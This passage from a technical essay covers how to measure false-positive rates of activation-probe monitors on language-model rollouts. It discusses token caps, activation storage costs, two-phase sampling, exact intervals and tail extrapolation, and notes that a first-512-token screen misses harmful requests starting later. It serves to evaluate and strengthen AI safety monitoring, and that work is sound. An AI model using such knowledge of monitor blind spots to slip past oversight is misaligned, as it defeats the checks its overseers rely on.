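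If the detector takes the maximum, they only have to remember each rollout's highest score so far:

$$m_0 = -\infty, \qquad m_j = \max(m_{j-1}, s_j).$$

After the last token, this running maximum is the rollout's score. At 4 bytes each, 10,000 scores take 40 KB. The false-positive rate at any threshold is the share of scores above it, so testers can change the threshold without running the model again. Gao's method of setting a threshold also needs only the highest score of each unit.

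Capturing the activations barely slows the model down. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the agent tests, Gao found no detectable delay with one input at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight at once. The captured activations took up 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on the length of the input.

Those measurements don't include running the probe or writing to disk. Writing 4 MiB at 200 MB per second takes 21 milliseconds, nearly as long as the 26 milliseconds Gao measured for a forward pass (one run of the model over a text) on a single input. Saving activations to a slow disk can therefore take far more time than capturing them.

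The less the testers keep, the fewer questions they can answer later without another forward pass.

| What the testers keep | Size | Try a new threshold | Try a new smoothing rule | Try a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of each rollout | 40 KB | Yes | No | No |
| Each new highest score and its position | about 0.8 MB | Yes | No | No |
| Every token's score | 328 MB | Yes | Yes | No |
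| Every activation in one layer | 671 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes, on that layer |

The second row costs little more than the first and also shows what any first-token cap would have done. Each time a token sets a new highest score for its rollout, the testers write down the score and the position. The first token above a threshold always sets a new high, because every token before it scored at or below the threshold. The list therefore gives the position of the first alarm at every threshold, not just the one used in the test. If the scores come in random order, an 8,192-token rollout has on average

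$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{8192} \approx 9.6$$

new highs. With 4 bytes for each score and 4 for each position, 10,000 rollouts take about 0.8 MB. Rollouts whose scores climb steadily would need more.

Probes with more complicated rules can also run without stored activations. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens, which seems to require keeping them all until the end. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. For one head, let $a_n$ be the number that determines token $n$'s weight and $v_n$ its score. The probe keeps the total weight so far, $Z_n$, and the average so far, $A_n$, and updates them with each new token:

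$$Z_n = Z_{n-1} + e^{a_n}, \qquad A_n = A_{n-1} + \frac{e^{a_n}}{Z_n}\,(v_n - A_{n-1}).$$

In practice it stores the logarithm of $Z_n$, since $Z_n$ itself can get too large for the computer to represent. Each head needs two numbers, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a million. The rolling-means probe also has to store the numbers for the last ten tokens.

The main drawback of keeping only scores is that testing a new probe requires another forward pass over the rollouts. Testers can reduce this problem by running many probes in the same pass. A hundred linear probes would add less than a ten-thousandth of the model's own computation, and their highest scores for the 10,000 rollouts would fit in 4 MB. One pass could score all 100 versions of a probe design that Kramár and colleagues trained.

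### Stopping at the first alarm

Testers who want the false-positive rate at a single threshold can stop reading a rollout as soon as one token crosses it, because no later token can cancel the alarm. This also works for MultiMax, since each head's maximum can only rise, but not for a detector that averages over the whole rollout.

Stopping at the first alarm saves very little on harmless text, because almost no harmless rollouts raise one. Testers have to read those rollouts to the end, since even the last token might raise an alarm. In the worked case, 500 of the 10,000 rollouts raise an alarm, on average about halfway through. Early stopping therefore skips about half the tokens in 5% of the rollouts, or 2.5% of all tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it skips 0.025%. A first-token cap saves far more only because it also cuts off rollouts that have not raised an alarm but still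 could.

Stopping early also limits which thresholds the testers can try later. Suppose the threshold is 0 and reading stops at a token that scores +1.2. The rollout would raise an alarm at any threshold below 1.2, but the result at a threshold of 2 is unknown, because a later token might have scored +5. The testers can always lower the threshold, since they have read every token of the rollouts that raised no alarm. To raise it, they would need to read every token of every rollout and keep each rollout's maximum score.

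### What each cap saves

Testing a probe requires running the model, storing its activations and reading them back. A first-token cap reduces the work in all three steps, because the model never processes the rest of the rollout. A random-token cap doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the model, because the model still has to process the full text.

| Design | Tokens the model processes | Data stored | Data read back |
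|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 81.92 million | 671 GB | 671 GB |
| First 512 tokens of each rollout | 5.12 million | 42 GB | 42 GB |
| Random 512 tokens, others discarded at once | 81.92 million | 42 GB | 42 GB |
| Random 512 tokens, read from a full store | 81.92 million | 671 GB | between 42 and 671 GB |
| 625 whole rollouts | 5.12 million | 42 GB | 42 GB |
| All tokens, keeping only each rollout's highest score | 81.92 million | 40 KB | 40 KB |

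If compute for running the model is the limit, the testers can use 625 whole rollouts, which take about as much compute as the first-token cap and give an unbiased rate. The whole rollouts take slightly more, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so tokens late in a rollout need more compute. If disk space is the limit, the testers can keep the highest scores, which take up a millionth of the space that either cap needs. A random-token cap is hard to justify for testing a finished probe, because the model has already done nearly all the computation needed to score a token by the time the testers drop it.

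### Reading scattered tokens from disk

Sometimes the full set of activations is already on disk, and testers want to save time by reading only a random sixteenth of it. How much time this saves depends on the storage.

Suppose a hard disk takes 5 milliseconds to move to a new position and then reads 200 MB per second. Reading one 8 KiB activation takes 0.04 milliseconds, so fetching 5.12 million scattered activations one at a time would take about seven hours, nearly all of it spent moving. Reading all 81.92 million in order would take 56 minutes. Reading in order is faster because the sampled tokens are on average only 16 apart, and the disk can read about 120 activations in the time it takes to move once.

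This is one reason data formats for machine learning tend to be designed for reading in order. *GetBatch* (2026) describes WebDataset, which packs many samples into one archive file so that programs can read them sequentially. According to the paper, this greatly speeds up reading from rotating disks and network storage.

Other systems handle scattered reads much better. *PRISM* (2026) tested a network storage system with a program that reads files in 8 KB pieces, about the size of one activation here. Reading in random order took only 9–13% longer than reading in sequence. The order may not even have caused this difference, because only the sequential test could use copies of recently read data in memory. Sequential reading was 4–13% slower without those copies than with them. On a system like that, a random-token cap could save most of the reading time.

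Compression can cancel the saving on any kind of disk. Files often hold activations in compressed chunks, and a program has to decompress a whole chunk to get at one activation in it. If the testers keep each token with probability 1/16, the chance that they need nothing from a chunk of $C$ tokens is

$$\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^C.$$

This is 36% for chunks of 16 tokens but only 0.16% for chunks of 100, so with chunks of 100 they would read almost the entire file.

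*Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) reports times for a similar case, a store of a million vectors in chunks of 1,000. Retrieving a single vector requires decompressing up to 1,000, which takes 2.66 milliseconds. At that speed, decompressing each of the 81,920 chunks in the worked case once would take 3.6 minutes. Decompressing a chunk again for each of the 5.12 million sampled tokens would take 3.8 hours. The paper's vectors have 768 numbers each, so both times would be longer for activations with 4,096.

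*Atompack* (2026) describes the same problem for molecular data. In HDF5, a common scientific file format, arrays divided into chunks are efficient to read from start to finish, but this advantage can disappear when a program reads complete records in random order. The paper proposes a layout that lets a program look up and read each record separately, so the amount of data it reads doesn't depend on the order.

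Even then, each request to the storage system adds a fixed delay. *scDataset* (2025) reports that, for single-cell gene activity data also stored in HDF5, combining 1,024 small requests into one made reading more than 15 times as fast, even though the program read the cells in order.

Testers who already have the full store can avoid all this by reading it once in order, scoring every token and saving the scores. That takes 56 minutes on the slower disk, and reading back the 328 MB of scores takes less than two seconds.

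### Storing or recomputing

Google DeepMind and Anthropic give opposite advice on whether to store activations for training. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend storing them. They ran Gemini once on TPU machines, saved the activations, and then tested probes on ordinary processors. They could also train probes on a small TPU machine instead of the much larger system that a full Gemini model needs. This made it much faster to try new probe designs.

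According to Kramár and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues recommend generating activations afresh during training. Kramár's team attributes the difference from its own approach to the number of layers the probes read. Its probes read one layer, while Anthropic's can join the activations of several layers into one long vector, which multiplies both the storage and the loading time.

The choice also depends on how often the team will use the activations. Suppose a forward pass over all the rollouts takes time $F$, writing the activations takes $W$ and reading them back takes $R$. If the team runs its first test during the forward pass, storing the activations saves time after $k$ further tests when

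$$k > \frac{W}{F - R}.$$

If a forward pass takes one hour, and writing and reading the activations take 56 minutes each on the slower disk, storage saves time only after about 14 further tests. On the faster disk, where writing and reading take 5.6 minutes each, it saves time from the first further test. If reading takes longer than the forward pass, storage never saves time. A team that wants to test a single finished probe once has no reason to store the activations.

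Training a probe reuses the activations far more. Kramár and colleagues went through their short training data 1,000 times. Reading 671 GB from the slower disk that often would take 39 days, so they loaded the data into memory once. The activations of their long prompts were too large for this, so the team had to keep moving data between TPU memory and the host computers' memory. A custom loading system made their chips about five times as busy, but training cost still rose 22-fold, which they attribute to the extra work of moving data.

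Testing needs only one pass, so the 22-fold increase doesn't apply to it. For the long test prompts, the team had many CPU workers each load a random part of the data. This suits a detector that takes a maximum, because even if several workers split one rollout's stored activations, the highest of their results is the rollout's score. Workers can also handle different rollouts. If the storage system could supply 100 workers at 200 MB per second each, they would read the 671 GB in 34 seconds.

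Compressing stored activations saves space but can change the scores. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training cross-layer transcoders, networks that imitate part of a language model's computation using features people can interpret. Training one requires activations from every layer, which would take about 20 TB uncompressed for a 16-layer model and 300 million tokens of text. The software rounds each number to one byte and then compresses the result in fixed-size chunks. The paper reports that this reduced the total to about 4 TB, but the highest compression ratio it gives, 3.6, would leave 5.6 TB.

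Rounding causes a 12.5% error in the reconstructed activations. This may be acceptable for training, but it is risky for a false-positive rate based on maximum scores. Suppose every token of a harmless rollout scores −1, the threshold is 0, and rounding adds an independent random error to each score with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each token then has only a 0.04% chance of crossing the threshold, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of 8,192 tokens crosses it and raises a false alarm that the full activations would not.

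Rounding can also remove alarms, so its error has no fixed direction, unlike a token cap's. Testers can avoid the problem by scoring the activations before they compress them. If they have only the compressed files, they can rerun the model on a few dozen rollouts and compare the highest scores.

### Caches built for training

Many stored collections of activations leave out most of the tokens because people built them to train models, which often takes far fewer. Koriagin and colleagues measured how many different activations it takes to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features. Their largest runs used 1.28 billion activations, which would take up 9.54 TiB (about 10.5 TB) if each were stored once.

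They found that the smallest autoencoders did almost as well with 20 million activations repeated 64 times, which take 152.6 GiB. The largest needed 160 million, or 1.19 TiB. They judged this mainly by explained variance, the share of the variation in new activations that the autoencoder reproduces, and accepted a loss of 0.005 from the best result. With half that tolerance, several autoencoders needed twice as many activations. In one of the smaller runs, storing 1 million activations instead of 128 million lowered explained variance substantially, from 0.639 to 0.580.

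Explained variance is an average over all activations, so a handful of unusual tokens hardly affects it, but the any-alarm rate can depend entirely on those tokens. Suppose each of the 500 alarming rollouts in the worked case has a single token above the threshold, and a team keeps a random 1 in 64 of all tokens. About eight of the 500 alarming tokens remain, so the measured false-positive rate falls from 5% to 0.08%, even though an autoencoder trained on the same tokens might explain as much variance as one trained on all of them.

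Koriagin and colleagues make a related point about training. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of activations, a random set of $U$ activations contains no example of it with probability $(1-p)^U$, and training on the same set again doesn't add one. A network can do well on average without the rarest features, but false positives at a rate of 0.05% are themselves rare cases.

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) train sparse autoencoders to steer image generators away from unsafe pictures. Their activation cache drops data in three ways. They save activations from every sixth step of image generation, keep a fixed set of token positions within each saved step, and compress each activation to 1,024 numbers.

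All three measures would cause problems for anyone using such a cache to measure false positives. A detector that runs on every step could raise an alarm at one of the five steps the cache skips. A probe trained on full activations won't work on the compressed ones. And because every image uses the same token positions, a detector that tends to raise alarms in one part of the picture might have nearly all its false alarms at positions the cache never includes, and adding more images wouldn't fix that. If the team drew new positions for each image, these errors would average out, but the any-alarm rate would still be too low.

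In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) saved activations at regular intervals instead. Their public archive of about 3 TB contains activations from five layers at every tenth token of the models' written reasoning. They were studying the path that activations follow as a model works on a problem, and points at regular intervals are enough for that.

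Regularly spaced tokens would also detect runs of alarms better than random tokens. If a team keeps every sixteenth token from a random starting point, it catches a run of $K$ consecutive alarming tokens with probability $K/16$, or with certainty if $K$ is 16 or more. It would therefore measure the correct 5% in the worked case, where random tokens gave 3.2%. It would catch 25% of four-token runs, against 23% with random tokens, and both methods would catch 6.25% of single alarming tokens. Regular spacing can go wrong when the text repeats at regular intervals. In a long table where every row has 16 tokens and the same column sets off the probe, the team would see an alarm in every row or in none.

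## When a partial cap is acceptable

A token cap is acceptable when the tokens it drops can't change the decision based on the evaluation. The tests below are for detectors that take the maximum token score, where a cap can remove alarms but never add them. Detectors that average token scores need full coverage, because a cap can raise or lower their measured false-positive rate.

### Tests for a capped result

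A token cap is acceptable when the test covers exactly the part of each conversation that the detector will read in deployment. For example, if a company screens only the first 512 tokens of every conversation, a test on those tokens measures the right false-positive rate. A test on 512 random tokens would not, and the result no longer applies if the company later lets the detector read further. The detector will also miss any harmful request that starts after token 512, and the false-positive rate doesn't measure those misses.

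A cap also does little damage if few rollouts are long enough for it to cut. A rollout can lose its alarm only if the cap shortened it, so

$$\text{full rate} \le \text{capped rate} + \text{share of rollouts that the cap shortened}.$$

If 40 of 10,000 rollouts run past 20,000 tokens, a 20,000-token cap can understate the false-positive rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. A team can usually ignore that error if its target rate is 5%, but not if it is 0.05%.

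A cap is fine for estimating a per-token rate if the testers draw the tokens at random, because the estimate is then unbiased, as in the worked case. They might use this rate to predict how many words a detector will highlight on a reviewer's screen.

A partial cap is acceptable when the capped rate already exceeds the false-positive budget. If the budget is 0.1% and the detector raises alarms on 30 of 10,000 capped rollouts, the rate on the full rollouts is at least 0.3%, whatever the other tokens contain. Allowing for chance, the capped rate on similar traffic is at least 0.2%. The testers can reject the detector at its current threshold without scoring the remaining 76.8 million tokens.

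A low capped rate proves much less. If the cap keeps only the first 512 tokens, the capped rate proves nothing about the rest. If it keeps a random sixteenth of the tokens, the full rate is at most 16 times the expected capped rate, as in the calibration example. If one of 10,000 capped rollouts raises an alarm, the upper 95% limit on the capped rate is 0.047%, which puts the full rate below 0.76%. That bound is low enough for a 1% budget but far too high for a 0.1% one.

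A cap can save time in early development, when a researcher is discarding dozens of bad probes and nobody will rely on the rates. The final figure should come from full coverage, which needs little storage if the researcher keeps only running maxima. The cap may still lead the researcher to discard the wrong probe.

### Comparing two detectors under the same cap

A cap can affect detectors differently if they make their mistakes in different places, so the one with the lower capped rate may not be better. For example, detector A might react to security instructions at the start of some rollouts, while detector B reacts to code that usually appears later.

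| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a false alarm in the first 512 tokens | 200 | 40 |
| Rollouts whose false alarms all come later | 0 | 460 |
| Rate under the cap | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Rate with full coverage | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The team would choose B, which has two and a half times as many false alarms. If it then lowered B's threshold until both detectors had a capped rate of 2%, B would do even worse on complete rollouts.

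Sampling tokens at random can still rank detectors in the wrong order. If, out of 10,000 negative rollouts, one detector has a single token that triggers a false alarm in each of 500, and another has a run of 64 such tokens in each of 100, their true false-positive rates are 5% and 1%. Measured on a random sixteenth of the tokens, the rates would be about 0.31% and 0.98%.

In Google DeepMind's tests, the attention and MultiMax probes had the same false-positive rate on short harmless prompts but very different rates on long ones, although the long prompts also differed from the short ones in content.

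A token cap can't reverse the order of the false-positive rates for two thresholds on the same probe, because every rollout that alarms at the higher threshold also alarms at the lower one, with or without a cap. The cap can still distort the gap between the two rates. It can also reverse the order of two different probes, so the team can compare those by running both on the same random sample of whole rollouts. With 625 rollouts, A would have about 12 false alarms and B about 31, which is enough to rank them correctly nearly every time.

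### Reading some of the silent rollouts to the end

Testers who already have capped results can turn them into an unbiased estimate. They draw a random sample of the silent rollouts, meaning those with no alarm under the cap, and read these to the end. If $C$ of the $N$ rollouts raise an alarm under the cap, and $x$ of the $n$ silent ones in the sample raise one later, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{C}{N} + \frac{N-C}{N}\cdot\frac{x}{n}.$$

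Suppose 30 of 10,000 rollouts raise an alarm under the cap. The testers then continue past the cap on 600 of the rollouts that raised no alarm, and 6 of them raise one. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.3% + (99.7% × 1%), or about 1.3%.

To see that it is unbiased, let $L$ be the number of silent rollouts that would raise an alarm if the testers read all of them to the end. The sample is random, so $x/n$ averages $L/(N-C)$. The estimate therefore averages

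$$\frac{C}{N} + \frac{N-C}{N}\cdot\frac{L}{N-C} = \frac{C+L}{N},$$

which is the true rate for the $N$ rollouts. The proof works for any cap, including one that keeps only the first tokens, because every silent rollout has a chance of a full reading. It relies on every capped alarm being a real alarm of the full detector. For a detector without this property, the testers would also have to read a sample of the rollouts that raised an alarm under the cap.

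Survey statisticians call this two-phase or double sampling. They use "two-stage" for a different design, such as drawing schools and then pupils within each school. *Stage vs phase, again* (2026), a statistician's blog post, calls the distinction mostly a "shibboleth", because the same weighting formulas work for both.

The weights matter because the six alarms in the 600 sampled rollouts stand for about 100 in the 9,970 silent ones. Without the weights, the 36 observed alarms would give a rate of 0.36% if divided by all 10,000 rollouts, or 5.7% if divided by the 630 whose full result is known. Medical researchers call this error verification bias. *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (Alonzo and Pepe, 2003) compares several ways to avoid it.

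The estimate also needs an interval, because it depends heavily on six alarms. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from the rate at which six or more alarms would have a 2.5% chance to the rate at which six or fewer would. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the two limits as quantiles of a beta distribution:

$$p_L = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.025;\, x,\, n-x+1), \qquad p_U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(0.975;\, x+1,\, n-x).$$

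For 6 in 600, the lower and upper bounds are 0.37% and 2.16%. Multiplying both by 0.997 and adding the capped 0.3% gives an interval of 0.67% to 2.46% for the 10,000 rollouts.

The textbook alternative, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For the silent rollouts it would give 0.20% to 1.80%, with an upper limit noticeably lower than the exact interval's. The exact interval is often wider than necessary, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that it is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. It therefore seems the better choice for a safety limit based on six events.

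### Does the cap pay for itself?

Scoring 10,000 rollouts up to the cap covers 5.12 million tokens, and scoring 600 of them to the end adds 4.61 million. The same total, 9.73 million tokens, would cover about 1,190 whole rollouts. The table compares the two designs at a true rate of 1.3%. The last row assumes that scoring up to the cap detects 1.2 of the 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.3.

| Design | Typical error |
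|---|---|
| Cap catches 0.3 points, then 600 silent rollouts | 0.39 points |
| About 1,190 whole rollouts | 0.31 points |
| Cap catches 1.2 points, then 600 silent rollouts | 0.12 points |

In the original example, the cap made the estimate worse. The testers would have done better to ignore it and read whole rollouts from the start.

The reason is easiest to see from the variances. Let $p$ be the full rate, $c$ the capped rate, and $m$ the number of whole rollouts that the same budget covers. Leaving aside a small correction for drawing from a limited collection, the variances are

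$$\frac{(p-c)(1-p)}{n} \quad\text{for the two-phase design,}\qquad \frac{p(1-p)}{m} \quad\text{for whole rollouts.}$$

The cap removes the uncertainty about the alarms it catches but leaves fewer full readings for finding the others. It reduces the overall uncertainty only if the share of alarms it misses, $(p-c)/p$, is smaller than $n/m$. Here $n/m$ is about one half and the cap missed 77% of the alarms, so it does not help.

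A better split of the budget would help, but not by much. Suppose a capped reading costs a fraction $f$ of a full one and catches a fraction $k$ of the false alarms. If the testers are estimating the rate on future traffic and false alarms are rare, the variance is roughly $c/N + (p-c)/n$. With the best choice of $N$ and $n$, it is

$$\left(\sqrt{kf}+\sqrt{(1-k)(1-f)}\right)^2$$

times the variance from whole rollouts. This equals 1 when $k = f$, so a cap can improve the estimate only if it catches a larger share of the alarms than of the tokens. In the example, $f$ is 1/16 and $k$ is 0.23. The best design would cap about 2,360 rollouts and read about 1,110 of the silent ones to the end, for a typical error of 0.32 points instead of 0.33. If the cap caught 92% of the alarms, the best design would halve the error.

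Medical researchers reached a similar conclusion about surveys that give everyone a cheap questionnaire and then interview only some people. Newman, Shrout and Bland (1990), in *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders*, used a mathematical model and data from 3,258 residents of Edmonton, Canada. They found that the design could improve efficiency, but that in some applications the gain might be too small to justify the extra complexity. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) includes cases where the two-phase design does worse. When the cheap test was right 80% of the time and the accurate one cost five times as much, giving everyone the accurate test was more precise for any condition affecting 10% to 50% of people.

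*Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) likewise calls such designs "not necessarily justified on efficiency grounds", but says they can help researchers find cases for a second study. A team testing a probe may also want both an estimate of the false-positive rate and a set of false alarms to study or use to retrain the probe. The two-phase example finds 36 false alarms on average, against about 15 from whole rollouts. Most of the extra ones would come from the first 512 tokens, so the set would overrepresent that part of the rollout.

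Two-phase sampling works much better when first-phase measurements predict second-phase results well. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (Ekman, 2026) applied it to predicting how fast programs will run on new processor designs. Ekman simulated a large random sample of short stretches of each program on one design, grouped them by measurements such as speed and memory delays, and then simulated one from each group on the other designs. The largest error for any program was 3%, compared with 60% for the industry's usual method.

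The testers could group the silent rollouts by their highest capped score in the same way. Suppose 1,970 of them came close to the threshold, and these contain 80 of the 100 later alarms. Reading 300 from this group and 300 from the other 8,000 would lower the typical error from 0.39 to 0.31 points. This grouping would only make the two-phase design as accurate as reading whole rollouts, though a better predictor could reduce the error further.

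If the capped scores already exist, for example from early development, the two-phase estimate becomes the better use of the money. The testers then pay only for reading the 600 silent rollouts to the end, which costs about as much as reading 560 whole ones. The two-phase estimate has a typical error of 0.39 points, compared with 0.46 for an estimate from 560 whole rollouts.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

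When false alarms are extremely rare, even a large sample of whole rollouts may contain none. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that, for rare failures in general, testing on ordinary prompts keeps the proportions right but measures rare events imprecisely. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the usual remedies are importance sampling, as with the question pairs, and extrapolation, which fits a curve to the highest scores and extends it. That paper fits a straight line to a model's highest risk scores and uses it to estimate the risk on rarer tasks.

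A common choice of curve is the generalized Pareto distribution, which under broad conditions describes the scores above a high cutoff $u$. If $S$ is a rollout's highest score and $t$ is the alarm threshold, the estimated false-positive rate is

$$P(S>t) = P(S>u)\left(1+\frac{\xi\,(t-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. If $\xi$ is positive, very high scores are relatively common. If it is zero, the formula becomes $P(S>u)\,e^{-(t-u)/\sigma}$, and if it is negative, the scores have an upper limit.

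Extrapolating to a higher threshold doesn't correct for dropped tokens, because a curve fitted to capped maxima estimates the capped rate, which is still too low for complete rollouts. To get from 512 tokens to 8,192, the testers would need an assumption about how the parts of a rollout are related. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the riskiest of $n$ future queries by raising a probability to the power $n$, which is right for independent queries. The parts of a conversation aren't independent, and assuming they were predicted far too many false alarms for most probes on the Gemini prompts.

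Even with full coverage, the estimated rate is sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose 500 of 10,000 rollouts have a highest score above a cutoff of 0, $\sigma$ is 1, and the threshold is 5. With $\xi = 0$, the estimated rate is 0.034%. The standard error of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, so values from −0.09 to 0.09 are plausible. Even if $\sigma$ is exactly right, the rate varies twelvefold over that range, from 0.0065% to 0.081%.

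Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such fits can mislead. Zhou scored four language models' responses to 30,000 prompts, using a classifier that gives a probability of toxicity, to test whether models with similar average scores, and similar averages over the worst tenth of their output, could still differ in $\xi$. Zhou fixed five checks in advance. Two required the models to be similar in those averages, and the other three covered the number of high scores, the fit of the curve, and whether $\xi$ stayed stable when the cutoff moved. Each of those three caught a false finding.

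In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, only 100 scores were above the cutoff. When Zhou added noise to one model's input, $\xi$ appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit still passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. In the extrapolation above, an error of 0.28 in $\xi$ would raise an estimate from 0.034% to 0.22%.

The classifier's scale caused another problem. Probabilities can't exceed 1, and clearly toxic texts piled up just below it. The fits at the 95th percentile gave $\xi$ between 0.9 and 1.2, as if extreme scores were very common, but the curve didn't fit three of the four models. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and moved the cutoff to the 99th percentile, the curve fitted all four and $\xi$ lay between −0.18 and 0. A linear probe's raw scores also have no upper limit, so testers should fit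 the curve to those scores before converting them to probabilities.

The last false finding came from trying five cutoffs. Two models seemed to differ in $\xi$ by 0.139 at the 97th percentile, but no pair passed at any of the other four cutoffs, and the estimate for one of the two models changed too much between nearby cutoffs. Reporting only the 97th percentile would have hidden that the difference depended on the cutoff.

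Zhou's study used one set of prompts, and on real data its checks have so far only rejected claims, so nobody knows how well they would recognise a true one. It also compared tail shapes rather than estimating false-positive rates, and it doesn't conclude that the method is useless for language models. Still, the same three problems could affect an extrapolated rate, so I would be wary of a rate that depends on extrapolation alone. Reading more whole rollouts requires no assumption about the tail.

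### What to report with the rate

A reader can judge a false-positive rate only if the testers state how they obtained it. A short table would hold a complete account for the two-phase example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One rollout |
| Aggregation rule | Maximum token score, without smoothing |
| Cap and choice of tokens | First 512 tokens of all 10,000 rollouts, and every token of 600 drawn at random from the 9,970 silent ones |
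| Length distribution | Every rollout has 8,192 tokens |
| Source of the threshold | Separate harmless rollouts, read in full |
| Independent negatives | 10,000 for the capped part and 600 for the rest, each from a different user |
| Estimate | 1.3% |
| Upper 95% bound | 2.3% |

Rollouts vary in length, so testers should report the median length, a high percentile such as the 99th, and the share of rollouts that the cap shortened. A reader can use that share to work out the maximum number of false positives the cap could have hidden. If the threshold was set on capped data, testers should say so even when the final test had full coverage, because the detector may produce more false positives than its target allows.

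The number of independent negatives can be much smaller than the number of rollouts. If a team generates 10,000 rollouts from 200 templates, and the 50 from each template nearly always get the same result, the test estimates the false-positive rate only slightly more precisely than 200 independent rollouts would.

This matters most when a test finds no false alarms. The estimate is then zero, and so is the lower limit of the exact interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls trivial. Only the upper bound is informative. The limit used for the question pairs, 3 divided by the number of negatives, approximates the exact bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

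$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3/n approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations could still have a complication rate of 3%. If 10,000 rollouts produce no false alarms, the upper bound is 0.03% if the rollouts are independent, but 1.5% if they provide only as much information as 200 independent ones.

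When a test caps tokens, the rule of three bounds only the false-positive rate on the capped rollouts. If 10,000 rollouts raise no alarm in a random sixteenth of their tokens, that bound is 0.03%. The bound on the rate for full rollouts is 16 times higher, or 0.48%, the same as if the testers had run 625 full rollouts without an alarm. If they kept only the first 512 tokens of each rollout, the test gives no bound on the full rate, however many rollouts they ran.
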